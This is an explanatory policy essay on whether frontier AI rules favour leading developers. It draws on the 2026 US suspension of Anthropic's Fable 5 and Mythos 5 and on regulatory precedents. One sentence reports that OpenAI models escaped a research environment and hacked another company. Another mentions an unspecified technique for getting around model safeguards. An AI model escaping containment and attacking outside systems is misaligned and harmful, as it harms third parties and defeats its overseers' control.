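On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI that expressly did not authorise compulsory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Cody's *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The table combines dates from the Center for American Progress, Goodman's *US government's clashes with AI pioneers over national security*, and Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*.

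| 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | – |
| 26 June | Gets permission to offer Mythos 5 to a limited list of US organisations | Previews GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, at the government's request |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts the order | – |
| 1 July | Restores Fable 5 worldwide | – |
| 8 July | – | Has clearance for a broad launch, according to press reports |

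Anthropic received the order even though, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), American officials and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a technique for getting around those safeguards. It replied that the technique had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find.

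Access to officials probably helped Anthropic get its models back. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), co-founder Tom Brown spoke several times with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the first weekend, and could explain to government specialists, line by line, how the models behaved under stress. OpenAI did not know what Anthropic and the White House were discussing, but held daily technical talks of its own. A start-up releasing its first frontier model might not have had such quick access to a cabinet secretary.

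The government's framework for reviewing new models creates another advantage for insiders. Officials reportedly finished it in early August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that in October it was still unclear which models the framework covered and who had access to it. A challenger that has not seen the framework cannot prepare for it. In the earlier article for the Center for American Progress, Conner also warned that a president could block one company's model while allowing a competitor's, perhaps a competitor he had invested in.

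### What delay costs a leader

A leader can bear a compliance bill more easily than a challenger can, but a delay can hurt the leader more because it has more sales to lose. According to Kahn, Anthropic's revenue was running at $47 billion a year in May 2026. If the suspension cost it 10 percent of its sales for 19 days, it lost nearly $250 million, about ten times the $25 million compliance bill assumed above. The 10 percent is only an illustration, and many customers may have switched to Anthropic's other models, which stayed available.

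Some of the damage may last longer than the suspension. The company warned in its prospectus that similar actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) concluded that American developers can lose their flagship products with little warning. The British government began studying what would happen if Britain lost access to such models, and that concern might eventually lead some customers to choose other suppliers.

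The effect of a delay on competition depends on who has to wait. Suppose a leader's new model is three months ahead of its nearest rival. If only the leader has to wait a month for approval, it has the best model for two months instead of three. If both wait a month, the leader keeps its three-month lead, but the lead starts a month later. If an American leader and an American challenger both wait but a Chinese developer does not, both lose ground to the Chinese company. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the restrictions could let Chinese developers gain ground in this way. It also reported that OpenAI did not want the process to become the "long-term default".

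In June 2026, the burden fell on whichever companies were releasing frontier models. Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026) observed that Google had the only frontier model without government conditions, mostly because it had not released one recently. Google had missed its planned June launch of Gemini 3.5 Pro. The lack of conditions may have gained Google customers, but Info-Tech reports no figures on this.

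Leading developers also sometimes delay their own work. According to Kahn, OpenAI paused parts of its AI training for two weeks after its models escaped a research environment and hacked another company in July. A rule requiring such a pause would have added little further delay.

The restrictions are strong evidence that government action can hurt a leader, but weaker evidence about how ordinary safety rules would work, because they were sudden and the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official quoted by Steptoe, could not tell whether the government had targeted Anthropic or was taking an extreme view of national security. A published rule with a fixed deadline for each decision would hurt leaders less because they could plan for it.

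The episode also complicates the accusation of regulatory capture. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's head of AI research, blamed Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" for what happened and wrote that "one reaps what one sows", according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. If Anthropic had been trying to win rules that protected it, it had lost control of the result. Sacks, Anthropic's best-known accuser, also opposed the restrictions, warning in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that the government was departing from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril".

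### How the type of rule matters

Duties on frontier developers most resemble those that apply once an American bank reaches $10 billion or $50 billion in assets. In Alvero and colleagues' simulation of those bank duties, the largest banks lost the most profit and gained almost no market share. The comparison fails for a challenger that needs to cross the threshold to compete. A bank can do well with $9 billion in assets, but a developer that stays below a computing threshold may not be able to match the leaders unless it has better training methods.

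A rule for everyone who deploys AI, such as one requiring employers to assess the software they use to screen job applicants, is closer to the rule requiring hazard plans at meat plants. A small employer would need much the same paperwork as a large one, so the rule would favour large employers. Its effect on AI developers is less predictable. Employers might prefer a well-known developer that supplies the documents they need, much as websites kept using Google after the GDPR. But employers could also avoid the rule by not using AI, whereas meat plants could not stop handling meat, and this would reduce the leading developers' sales. New companies that build on those developers' models might also find it harder to raise money, since venture deals in EU companies fell after the GDPR, according to NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025).

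Licensing is the type of rule most likely to protect incumbents, and its closest precedent is the certification of new cement plants. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), an opinion column, offers a more extreme precedent: the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, did not approve a single new major carrier in 40 years. But the Board controlled fares and routes, and limiting competition was part of its job. A safety regulator that licensed every model that passed a test would not limit the number of developers in the same way. The comparison with cement is imperfect too, because a cement company needed certification once per plant, while an AI developer might need a licence for every new model. Existing airlines and cement plants could keep operating while newcomers waited, but a leading AI developer would then have to wait for approval every few months.

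Many people think the United States already has a licensing system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the June order a de facto involuntary licensing regime. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* expected government involvement to become normal for frontier releases. Anthropic agreed to coordinate its future launches with the government as a condition of getting Fable back.

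Liability, which makes developers pay for harm their models cause, has no close match among the older cases. The nearest is the legal risk that made websites cautious about small advertising vendors under the GDPR. Most of the cost grows with use, so the leaders would pay the most in total. A small developer might even have an advantage, because a company worth $100 million cannot pay for $1 billion of harm and so has less to lose than one that can. But cautious customers may, for the same reason, choose a large developer that could compensate them. Liability could be especially hard on open-weight developers if courts held them responsible for what other people did with their models, since they cannot withdraw a model once people have downloaded it.

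### What researchers have measured so far

Little research has directly tested whether AI rules favour the leading developers, partly because the rules are so new. Early studies have compared AI companies in Europe and elsewhere since the EU proposed its AI Act in 2021, but their results conflict on whether the Act discouraged start-ups or innovation. Even a clear fall in start-ups would not show that the leading developers earned more.

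*Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examined how developers on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, responded to the AI Act. It searched more than 4.2 million descriptions of models and other projects, one million discussions and 73 million recorded changes for explicit references to the Act. Model developers mostly referred to it when documenting their own work, while people who made small applications also built tools to help others comply.

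The study recommends that platforms provide automated checks and document templates. This could reduce large developers' advantage, because a platform would do the work once instead of thousands of small developers each having to do it. But a search for references to the Act would miss developers who quietly gave up on a model because of it, so the study provides little evidence about competition.

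Share prices may eventually provide better evidence. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) tests whether American shares that are more sensitive to news about AI risks earn different returns. This news peaked around policy events such as the passage of the EU's Act and the companies' voluntary safety commitments. The test shows whether investors want a higher return for bearing a risk. An event study of the kind economists used for cotton dust would instead test whether a particular rule made one developer more valuable than another. Anthropic was still preparing to list its shares in October 2026, so it had no public share price when the government stopped it from selling Fable.
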